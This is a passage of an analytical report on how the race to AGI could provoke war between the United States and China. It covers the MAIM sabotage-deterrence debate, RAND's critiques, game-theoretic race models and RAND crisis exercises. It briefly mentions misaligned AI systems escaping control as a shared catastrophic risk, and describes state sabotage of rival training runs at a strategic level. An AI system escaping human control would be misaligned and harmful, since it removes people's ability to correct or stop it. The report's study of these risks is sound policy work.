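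Brundage thinks the Cold War is less reassuring than people suppose. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a fairly stable balance only after years of developing theories of deterrence, talking to each other and agreeing on confidence-building measures. AI could transform the strategic position within weeks or months, or leaders could think it was about to. They might then expect to become permanently unable to protect themselves soon.

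Brundage doesn't explain how attacking would save a state whose rival could still retaliate, or say whether the attack would involve sabotage, conventional missiles or nuclear weapons. He also gives no probability for this kind of war, but he thinks an international crisis or something worse is the likely outcome if governments and companies continue as they are.

Fearon and Brundage consider attacks by different states. Fearon asks whether the state with AGI could disarm its rival, while Brundage asks what the rival would do if it expected this. The rival's leaders would have little reason to panic if they accepted Fearon's reasoning, but they might not accept it, and they would hear frightening claims from their own advisers and from American companies.

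Mueller, whose chapter is mainly about strategies for averting attacks on AI projects, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching. The volume's editors infer that a state could attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Mueller is fairly calm about a great-power war. He notes that hostility between states is common but war is rare, and he expects large wars to remain the easiest to deter because everyone can see how destructive they would be, though he finds limited or deniable attacks more tempting to states.

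Mueller also doubts that Chinese leaders would necessarily want to interfere. They might let the United States reach AGI first, copy the results and hope to make better use of them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Pimpale expects that the mere belief that AI could defeat their deterrents would lead states to build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. They might also prepare to attack each other's satellites and chip factories. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, predicts that states confident they can retaliate are likely to be less willing to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear systems, while states that fear for their weapons may take more risks to speed up their response.

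The same article describes how people tend to overestimate a new technology at first and underestimate it later. The early period looks especially dangerous for nuclear forces, because officers may trust a faulty warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a warning of an American missile attack as a malfunction. An officer with an AI warning system might be less inclined to doubt it, even though its developers would have had to train it on simulated attacks for lack of real ones.

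AI has already led one nuclear power to misread another, according to a CNN story about an incident in spring 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the story, saying that a chatbot gave an American analyst false information that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and that armed personnel were preparing to board when officials found the mistake. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the episode as a narrow escape from catastrophe, but all three accounts depend on CNN's four unnamed sources, and boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war.

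Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, with plans that include deploying more strategic weapons. Much of this began before governments took AGI seriously, so it is weak evidence of how they would react to a sudden loss of deterrence. Winter-Levy warns that attempts to protect nuclear forces can also make accidents more likely, for instance if launchers drive faster or junior officers have authority to fire.

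### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. Her chapter applies Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Outsiders can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't easily see progress in private code and data. Kreps therefore argues that reaching AGI quickly, with enough openness for others to follow the progress, could be safer than many years of uncertainty.

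She also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. A government could use it to work out how a rival might react to a blockade, or what sanctions would do to its own economy. Governments and companies would run their own systems but agree on common ways of testing them and presenting the results. She argues that even partial agreement about the likely consequences of a military move would give diplomats a starting point.

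Two of her fellow contributors give reasons to doubt this. Fearon argues that AGI will not be able to predict whether the United States and China will fight in a particular year, because that depends on too many small events that nobody can observe. Mueller expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because so many factors affect them and there are few past cases to learn from. Kreps's argument doesn't require perfect forecasts, and she accepts that leaders could do harm by treating a system's errors as neutral truth. But two governments could also run the same simulation with different assumptions about each other's intentions and end up disagreeing more than before.

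Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. It doesn't fit her argument about speed very well. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so most of those crises happened after both countries had the technology. Only later did they understand each other's forces better and have safer ways to communicate. If AGI follows the same course, its arrival won't end the uncertainty by itself.

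Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies in a close race have less time to make their systems safe. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers often got days or weeks with a new model, whereas some companies had earlier held models back for months. He worries that governments will also cut corners when they adopt AI for military use. One result could be a "flash war" (named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010), in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it.

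Kreps and Brundage also have very different timetables in mind, so a pace that Kreps would call fast might seem slow to Brundage. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

On nuclear deterrence, Brundage is more convincing than Fearon about speed, because Fearon's remedies work only if a threatened state has time to use them. Pruet and colleagues likewise argue that a state is less likely to strike if it thinks it has time to respond.

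Kreps's argument for openness doesn't depend on speed and is more convincing, but openness is hard to put into practice during a race. She recognises that a state which reveals its progress while its rival hides could be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. The information she wants states to share, such as test results and computing power used, would show how capable a rival's models are, but not whether its intelligence agencies had started using those models to look for submarines.

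## RAND's case against threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Kreps hoped that openness would keep an AI race peaceful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely instead on the threat of sabotage. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to become the sole owner of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), and they think this prospect will discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

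Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. The same month, RAND published a critique by three of its researchers, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which argued that the threat would neither be believable nor keep the peace. Outside RAND, Wildeford was also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

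### How sabotage is meant to keep the peace

According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, a state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. If the rival controls the system, it could dominate everyone else as the Conquistadors dominated the Aztecs. If the rival loses control, the system could endanger every country. Other states therefore have a reason to act before they know which will happen. A bid for a monopoly would trigger this preventive sabotage, especially if AI systems begin to do AI research without people and each generation builds the next.

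A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival is building and where. It could then use hackers or blackmailed insiders to corrupt a training run so that the finished model performs badly, much as Stuxnet quietly damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Bombing the data centre would come next, although Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. In the most desperate case, states would broaden the hostilities and threaten things unrelated to AI. Any wider conflict between the United States and China could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, although this is not a separate step.

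Hendrycks and his co-authors think this arrangement is stable because data centres are much easier to sabotage than to protect. A government that understands this will expect a bid for a monopoly to fail and won't make one. They believe the arrangement already exists and needs no treaty, but they want governments to maintain it. For example, governments could build data centres far from cities and agree on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They combine MAIM with efforts to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and keep the United States competitive.

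### Too many targets to hit without nuclear weapons

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later repeated five objections from the RAND critique and proposed an alternative. The only objection that mentions nuclear weapons directly is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using them. Another, that MAIM would make war more likely, concerns them indirectly, since a war between the two countries could become nuclear. The other three are about whether the threat would work.

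The objection about targets implies that a government threatening MAIM has two bad choices. It can attack with conventional weapons and leave most of the rival's AI industry standing, or attack with nuclear weapons and expect nuclear retaliation. A rival that understands this has little reason to stop its project. Mazarr and his co-authors therefore discuss nuclear weapons as a reason to disbelieve the threat, and do not predict that a state would use or threaten to use them over AI.

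However, an attacker might not need to hit hundreds of targets. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected the strongest arguments on both sides of the MAIM debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He points out that AI computing power is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage or destroy. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays the rival by at least six months, and a few well-chosen attacks might achieve that.

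How long a delay lasts depends on how the attacked country responds. Suppose its AI computing power doubles every year, both before and after an attack. Losing half of it sets the country back one year, and losing 90 percent sets it back about 3.3 years (log₂10). But if the leading project was using only a tenth of the country's chips, the government could give it all the surviving chips after a 90 percent loss, and it would have as many as before. The attack would then delay the project only by the time needed to move it. To gain more time, the attacker would have to keep attacking or also destroy the supply of new chips. Hundreds of targets is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an attacker would have to hit to cripple a country's AI industry, but it is too high for interrupting one training run.

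Even a small missile attack could cause a nuclear crisis. Delaney notes that if China fired its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, the United States apparently couldn't be sure the strike was non-nuclear. He thinks this might make China especially reluctant to use missiles.

China could avoid the problem by using agents inside the United States. Delaney's examples include secretly hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or blow up data centres. Drones are another possibility. CFR's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes how Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. In March, Iran had bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. These attacks show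 that data centres are vulnerable, but they all happened in conflicts that had already begun, so they are weak evidence that a state would start a war to destroy one.

Unlike Hendrycks and his co-authors, Delaney includes two kinds of nuclear attack among China's options. China could use tactical nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure, or explode warheads high above the United States to create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. A few such explosions might set AI development back by years, which would solve the problem of too many targets, but they would be nuclear attacks on a country that can retaliate. Delaney considers the nuclear options the least likely and thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the options escalate from cyberattacks.

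### Not knowing how close the rival is

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney partly answers this doubt by arguing that China has capable spies and good reason to watch American companies, which probably can't keep them out.

But stealing a company's secrets is easier than predicting their consequences, as Delaney also acknowledges. Even if a spy obtained test results showing that a new model can do most of the company's research, Chinese leaders would not know whether this would give the United States military dominance in six months, in ten years or never. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might dismiss accurate information.

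One problem with the threat is that there is no clear threshold for carrying it out. A nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event, but AI improves gradually. Even the automation of AI research, the most obvious warning sign, is likely to be gradual. If a company enlarges its training runs by 10 percent a month, they will be about ten times as large after two years (1.1²⁴), but no single month's increase would seem to justify a war.

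Delaney answers that a threat can work without a precise threshold. NATO has no published rule for when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. China could also begin with a small cyberattack to show that American progress had begun to alarm it, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse.

This is a good answer for the lower levels of sabotage. It is less convincing for missile strikes. Both sides can see an aircraft cross a border, but not a company training a larger model on its own land, so the company's government may see any attack as unprovoked. American leaders might also ignore the warnings. Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

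### A rival that finishes first

Mazarr also argues that MAIM gives states a reason to race. If superintelligence can protect its owner from attack, a state that builds it before anyone intervenes no longer has to fear sabotage. A threat meant to slow AI development would then encourage states to work quickly and in secret. The state that is behind would also have to attack early to be sure of acting in time.

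Delaney expects the final stage to take months or years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond. If progress were much faster, China might not have time to respond, and if it were much slower, the United States might never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. MAIM therefore works best at a pace between these two, and nobody knows whether AI will develop at that pace.

The objection fits poorly with Mazarr's own expectation that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields. If he is right, no state will suddenly become immune to attack. The objection is strongest against people who expect a sudden leap, such as Hendrycks and his co-authors.

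### Acting on a guess

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would be deeply destabilising. Each government would watch the other's AI projects with near-paranoia and be ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence. In their 2025 commentary, Rehman and colleagues said the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

They also think the comparison with MAD is backwards. MAD depended on each superpower being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither gained much by striking first. Mazarr admits that both sometimes tried to escape this situation by building weapons suited to a first strike. But MAIM depends on first strikes, because sabotage is useless once the rival has finished building its AI.

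Small risks of error could add up under such a system. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two governments has a 1 percent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other is about to achieve a monopoly. Over five years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 70 percent (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). If the mistaken government responds by spoiling a training run, its rival may never find out why the model performed badly. A missile attack on a nuclear power would be much more dangerous, so the danger depends mainly on how severe a frightened government's first response is.

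Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). According to Delaney, they consider the comparison with MAD loose and think the argument for MAIM stands without it. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, threats of sabotage will come whether or not anyone approves of them, so governments should try to make them less dangerous.

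### Forecast or recommendation

That reply works only if MAIM is a correct forecast. Delaney separates the forecast, which he calls descriptive MAIM, from the recommendation, which he calls normative MAIM. Someone could expect China to sabotage American AI and still want the United States to prevent it. Critics often conflate the two claims, although MAIM's original proponents defended both.

Delaney splits the forecast into three claims and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that it will attack American AI and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead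 of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Taken literally, the same figures imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out damaging sabotage, and about a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. These figures can still be compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the likelihood of war, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert damage, which he considers the most likely forms of sabotage and which need not lead to war. He gives no separate probability for missile strikes or nuclear use.

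The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the total is sensitive to them. Adding 10 percentage points to each raises the total from 25 to 39 percent, while subtracting 10 lowers it to 15 percent. But Delaney at least specifies the attacker, the range of methods and the motive.

Whether MAIM is desirable depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares a future in which MAIM leads to nuclear war, one in which it leads the United States and China to slow down together, and one in which China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone. People who think researchers need many more years to make superintelligence safe may accept some risk of war to gain that time, but those who think nuclear war is the greater danger, or who expect an American monopoly to turn out well, probably won't accept that risk.

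For people who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests keeping AI companies' computer security below the highest level, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and sabotage them with hackers instead of missiles. He suggests hardening data centres and spreading training across many sites for those who would rather the United States raced ahead. In 2023 Matheny urged Congress to protect large models from theft, advice that a government can't fully follow while leaving its AI open to sabotage.

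### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would use its new capabilities with restraint to avoid seeming intent on subjugating others. It would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI programmes, and invest enough in developing and using AI to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience. The United States would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate its AI facilities, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control.

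Mazarr thinks this recreates what actually kept the nuclear peace, because an attacker would know that the victim could survive and retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

The plan also rests on Mazarr's expectation that power will shift gradually. Scientific discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so he thinks neither country will suddenly be able to dominate the other. He cites reports that Chinese experts expect a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. On this view, dangerous individuals and uncontrolled systems are a bigger threat than a rival's monopoly, and bombing data centres would not remove those threats.

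It is harder to say what the plan offers a government that doesn't share this view. Mazarr admits that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a single profound threshold could force one side to confront possible strategic defeat. If Chinese leaders believed such a threshold was close, an American promise would face the commitment problem, and Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve it.

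Patell and Guest explain why the usual penalties for breaking a promise might fail here. American voters might not punish a president for betraying China if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally refuse to deal with a state that has broken its word, but they might not be able to punish one that had become overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination difficult or impossible instead of only punishing it. Delaney suggests building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to create AI without this safeguard, though he thinks the United States may not want to restrict itself so tightly.

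Resilience could even lead a frightened rival to attack. If China expects American AI to overpower it and sees the United States moving its data centres underground, it may attack before the work is finished, believing this is its last chance to interfere. Resilience is more reassuring if China can also protect its own AI industry and nuclear forces. Mazarr wants both sides to feel secure in this way, but American export controls make it harder for China to keep up.

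Mazarr's plan has a better chance with a government that is worried but unsure. Patell and Guest argue that the United States may not have to remove all of an adversary's fears, only enough to keep it from choosing war. If the adversary expects to catch up in a few years, it needs to trust American restraint only until then. The plan would help in that situation, but it doesn't include a convincing way to reassure leaders who are certain they will soon be at an enemy's mercy.

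### A proposal to consider striking China

Most of this debate is about hypothetical Chinese sabotage of American AI, but *Superpowers and AGI* also considers American sabotage of Chinese AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on 27 August 2026. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He does not judge whether AGI will arrive but assumes for the sake of argument that it exists or is imminent.

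Stokes writes that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. His nine recommendations include talks with China about AGI and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also wants officials to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI.

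The possible interventions include military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". But Stokes also warned that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French summary of the report. At an online event a week after publication, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

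William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that bombing data centres over what China might do with them would be the height of recklessness. He warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) soon brought his criticism to Chinese-language readers. It acknowledged that a think-tank report is not government policy but argued that public talk of strikes damages relations anyway. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, took the proposal as a sign of American anxiety, according to 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026).

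RAND's objections to MAIM also apply to an American attack. The United States would have to find the right data centres, judge how close China was to AGI and destroy enough of its computing power to cause a useful delay, without starting a general war. Stokes's exercise might persuade American officials that they couldn't carry out such an attack. It would be harder to persuade Chinese officials that the United States had ruled one out. If they respond by hiding and dispersing their data centres, American intelligence will have even more trouble judging China's progress.

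## Mathematical models of the race to AGI

Arguments about sabotage depend on how each government expects the other to respond. Game theory makes those expectations explicit, so readers can check what follows from them. In 1950, RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* when two countries such as the United States and China would be in the same position.

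### A choice of speed

Abraham and colleagues define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their basic model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them then builds AGI. The country that builds it receives a benefit of A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later.

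If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is somewhere between 0 and 50 percent. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, whoever wins. This cost covers the misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, and instability between great powers. The average payoffs are:

| | Country 2 stays at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
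|---|---|---|
| Country 1 stays at baseline | Each gets 0.5A + 0.5B | Country 1 gets xA + (1 − x)B − c; country 2 gets (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Country 1 accelerates | Country 1 gets (1 − x)A + xB − c; country 2 gets xA + (1 − x)B − c | Each gets 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose country 2 stays at baseline. By accelerating, country 1 raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. But it also has to pay c, so it gains from accelerating only if

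(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If country 2 accelerates, country 1 loses c whatever it does, so it always gains by accelerating too. When the inequality holds, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although each would be better off by c if both held back.

When c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate. In either case, neither country gains by changing course alone. Both prefer the outcome in which they both hold back.

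### An example on each side of the threshold

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a 25 percent chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, which adds 20 to its expected value (0.25 × (100 − 20)). The threshold for c is therefore 20.

| Payoffs to countries 1 and 2 | c = 10 | c = 30 |
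|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Only country 1 accelerates | 70 and 30 | 50 and 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 and 50 | 30 and 30 |

When c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets a payoff of 70, compared with 60 if both hold back. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each ends up with 50. When c is 30, accelerating alone lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 50, so an agreement to hold back can last.

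Holding back is still risky when c is 30, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets only 10. It is worth the risk if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than two-thirds. In general, that chance must exceed (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, so countries need less trust if the catastrophe would be worse. If c were 200, any chance above 10 percent would be enough.

Abraham and colleagues argue that governments need ways to verify each other's restraint even when they agree about the danger. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where rivals cooperated because of a shared danger. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

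### When the race lasts for years

In a second version of the model, the countries choose their pace again in every round. AGI fails to appear in a given round with probability p, and until it appears the countries earn returns from less advanced AI. They don't know when AGI will arrive, so they don't know which round will be the last. If they did, they would have no reason to hold back in that round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the start.

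If each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

C is what each country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what a country earns per round by accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint lasts in the example where c is 30 only when F exceeds C by less than about 1.1. Profits from better AI products could therefore restart a race that both governments consider too dangerous.

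Repetition helps more if countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Without interim returns, their condition for stable restraint simplifies to

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

When c is 10 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the right-hand side is only 2. A country that cheats will probably not get AGI before its rival responds, so its head start is worth little, and it will lose 10 from the resulting race when AGI arrives. Restraint is therefore stable, even though the same numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma when the game is played once.

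Restraint breaks down in this example if the chance of AGI arriving in a round rises above 50 percent. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond, so better monitoring would help sustain restraint. But cooperation would become more fragile if both governments thought AGI was very close, which is also when they might be most tempted to use force. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI constant, although they acknowledge that it might change as knowledge accumulates. In their model, accelerating affects which country builds AGI first but not how soon it arrives.

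### Whether a worse catastrophe would slow the race

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, thinks fear of catastrophe will not stop a race that is already under way. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) assumes the rival is accelerating. Both countries suffer if AGI goes wrong, whichever of them deploys it, so the harm cancels out when a country compares accelerating with holding back. Likewise, in the earlier example, a country whose rival is accelerating gains 20 by doing the same, whether c is 10, 30 or 1,000.

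Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which countries deploy AGI even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because countries still deploy at the same point but expect a worse outcome. Tan contrasts this with mutually assured destruction, where the scale of the disaster is supposed to restrain both sides. The two cases probably differ because a state can avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking, but can't avoid a rival's runaway AI by not building its own.

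In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result by assuming that one country's caution reduces the danger even if the other races. In their model, each country either races or pauses, and a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses can still finish first, without that risk. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

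Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable countries if the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Both race if they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they may race or pause together, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. The size of the catastrophe matters in this last case because a country that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18 percent chance of finishing first safely.

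The results change if one country is far ahead. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both move at the same pace, it would pause whatever the other country did. The country behind would race unless it thought a catastrophe was at least 3.9 times as bad as winning was good. The leader might well consider stopping its rival by force, but Roussel and colleagues do not model that option.

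### Root's model of sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can harm each other. In the simplest version, they would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each intensifies competition and reduces stability.

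Repetition makes things worse here, whereas it can help countries cooperate in the model by Abraham and colleagues. One likely explanation is that cooperation in a repeated game depends on the victim being able to punish a cheat later, and a wonder weapon could take away that ability.

The last version adds risks that accumulate, including misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, which could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. Suppose every state or group with AGI has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 33 percent with two owners (1 − 0.98²⁰) and about 87 percent with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The United States and China would therefore both benefit from keeping the number at two, even if they remained rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated similarly in the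 1960s, when they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such an agreement would limit third parties but would not by itself stop the two main rivals from attacking each other.

Root's game includes sabotage and preemptive strikes, but the paper's abstract does not mention threats to use nuclear weapons or estimate how likely a strike is. An equilibrium shows what countries would do if they had the payoffs the modeller gave them, so it is not a forecast.

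### Adding an attack to the first model

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country can choose only its speed. It can't attack or make nuclear threats, and conflict between great powers appears only as one part of the cost c. War may therefore result when one country accelerates, but neither government can decide to start it. The report's list of eleven limitations does not include the lack of an option to use force.

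Suppose the example also allows sabotage, c is 10, and both countries have accelerated, so each expects 50. One country can give up 5 to sabotage the other, which raises its own chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. The saboteur then expects 65 and the victim 30. If both sabotage, the effects cancel out and each expects 45. Each country therefore does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so they face a second prisoner's dilemma, much like Root's.

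But sabotage could also support restraint if countries used it only in response to acceleration. If both start at the baseline pace, country 1 could earn 70 by accelerating alone. If country 2 can restore even odds through sabotage, however, country 1 gets only 50, less than the 60 it would get by holding back. Country 2 also has a reason to carry out the threat if it notices too late to catch up by accelerating, because sabotage gives it 45 instead of 30. This is the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

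In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that such threats could prevent a race, but are unsure whether governments should rely on them. They question how vulnerable large, perhaps state-backed AI projects would be to cyberattacks, and warn that better surveillance could make secret sabotage impractical. A government that wanted to stop a rival would then have to consider attacking openly.

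An open attack would carry a greater risk of nuclear retaliation, and as in the earlier examples of preventive attack, even a small risk would cancel the gain. Here that result depends on B being positive, meaning that even the loser benefits from AGI. If coming second were worth −1,000 instead of 20, and nuclear retaliation meant a loss of 1,000 for the attacker, the same attack would be worthwhile if the chance of retaliation was below 27 percent.

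Abraham and colleagues assume that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, but they acknowledge as a limitation that a race between two accelerating countries might be more dangerous. That could make nuclear threats more useful. If c is 10 when one country accelerates and 40 when both do, a country whose rival is accelerating gets 30 by holding back and only 20 by accelerating. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each government would want to convince the other that it will not give way, and might try to do so with a nuclear threat.

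Other simplifications also limit what the model can show about the use of force. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries are alike, move at the same time, and share the same information and perceptions. They leave out private companies, other states, and the possibility that the second country gains more than the first by copying it. If coming second were better, neither country would have much reason to race or to attack the leader. But a government that saw AGI as an ordinary commercial technology might not realise that it was provoking an attack from one that saw AGI as a threat to its survival.

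*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working on nuclear weapons while another watches with imperfect intelligence. Without a deal, the watching state waits to attack until the programme seems close to success. Depending on chance, the programme may succeed before the watching state notices, or the watching state may start a "mistaken" preventive war. A government watching a rival's AI would face the same two dangers.

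## What players did in RAND's AGI crisis exercises

The mathematical models assume that governments know their payoffs and act on them. In its Day After AGI exercises, RAND asks people to play senior American officials in a crisis caused by advanced AI, and records what they recommend. Many of the players have held real government posts, so the exercises give some idea of how the US government might treat a rival's AGI project. They show much less about how China might act, because no team plays its government.

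### How the exercises work

RAND's "The Day After" exercise method predates its AGI programme. RAND first used it to study nuclear proliferation and related intelligence questions. In 1995, RAND ran an exercise about attacks on information systems six times, with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry, according to its report *Strategic Information Warfare*.

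An AGI exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and the players reconsider their recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

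The crises take place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario says otherwise, players assume that politics, foreign relations and technical weaknesses are much as they are today. They represent the interests of their assigned office, but don't have to imitate the person who holds it.

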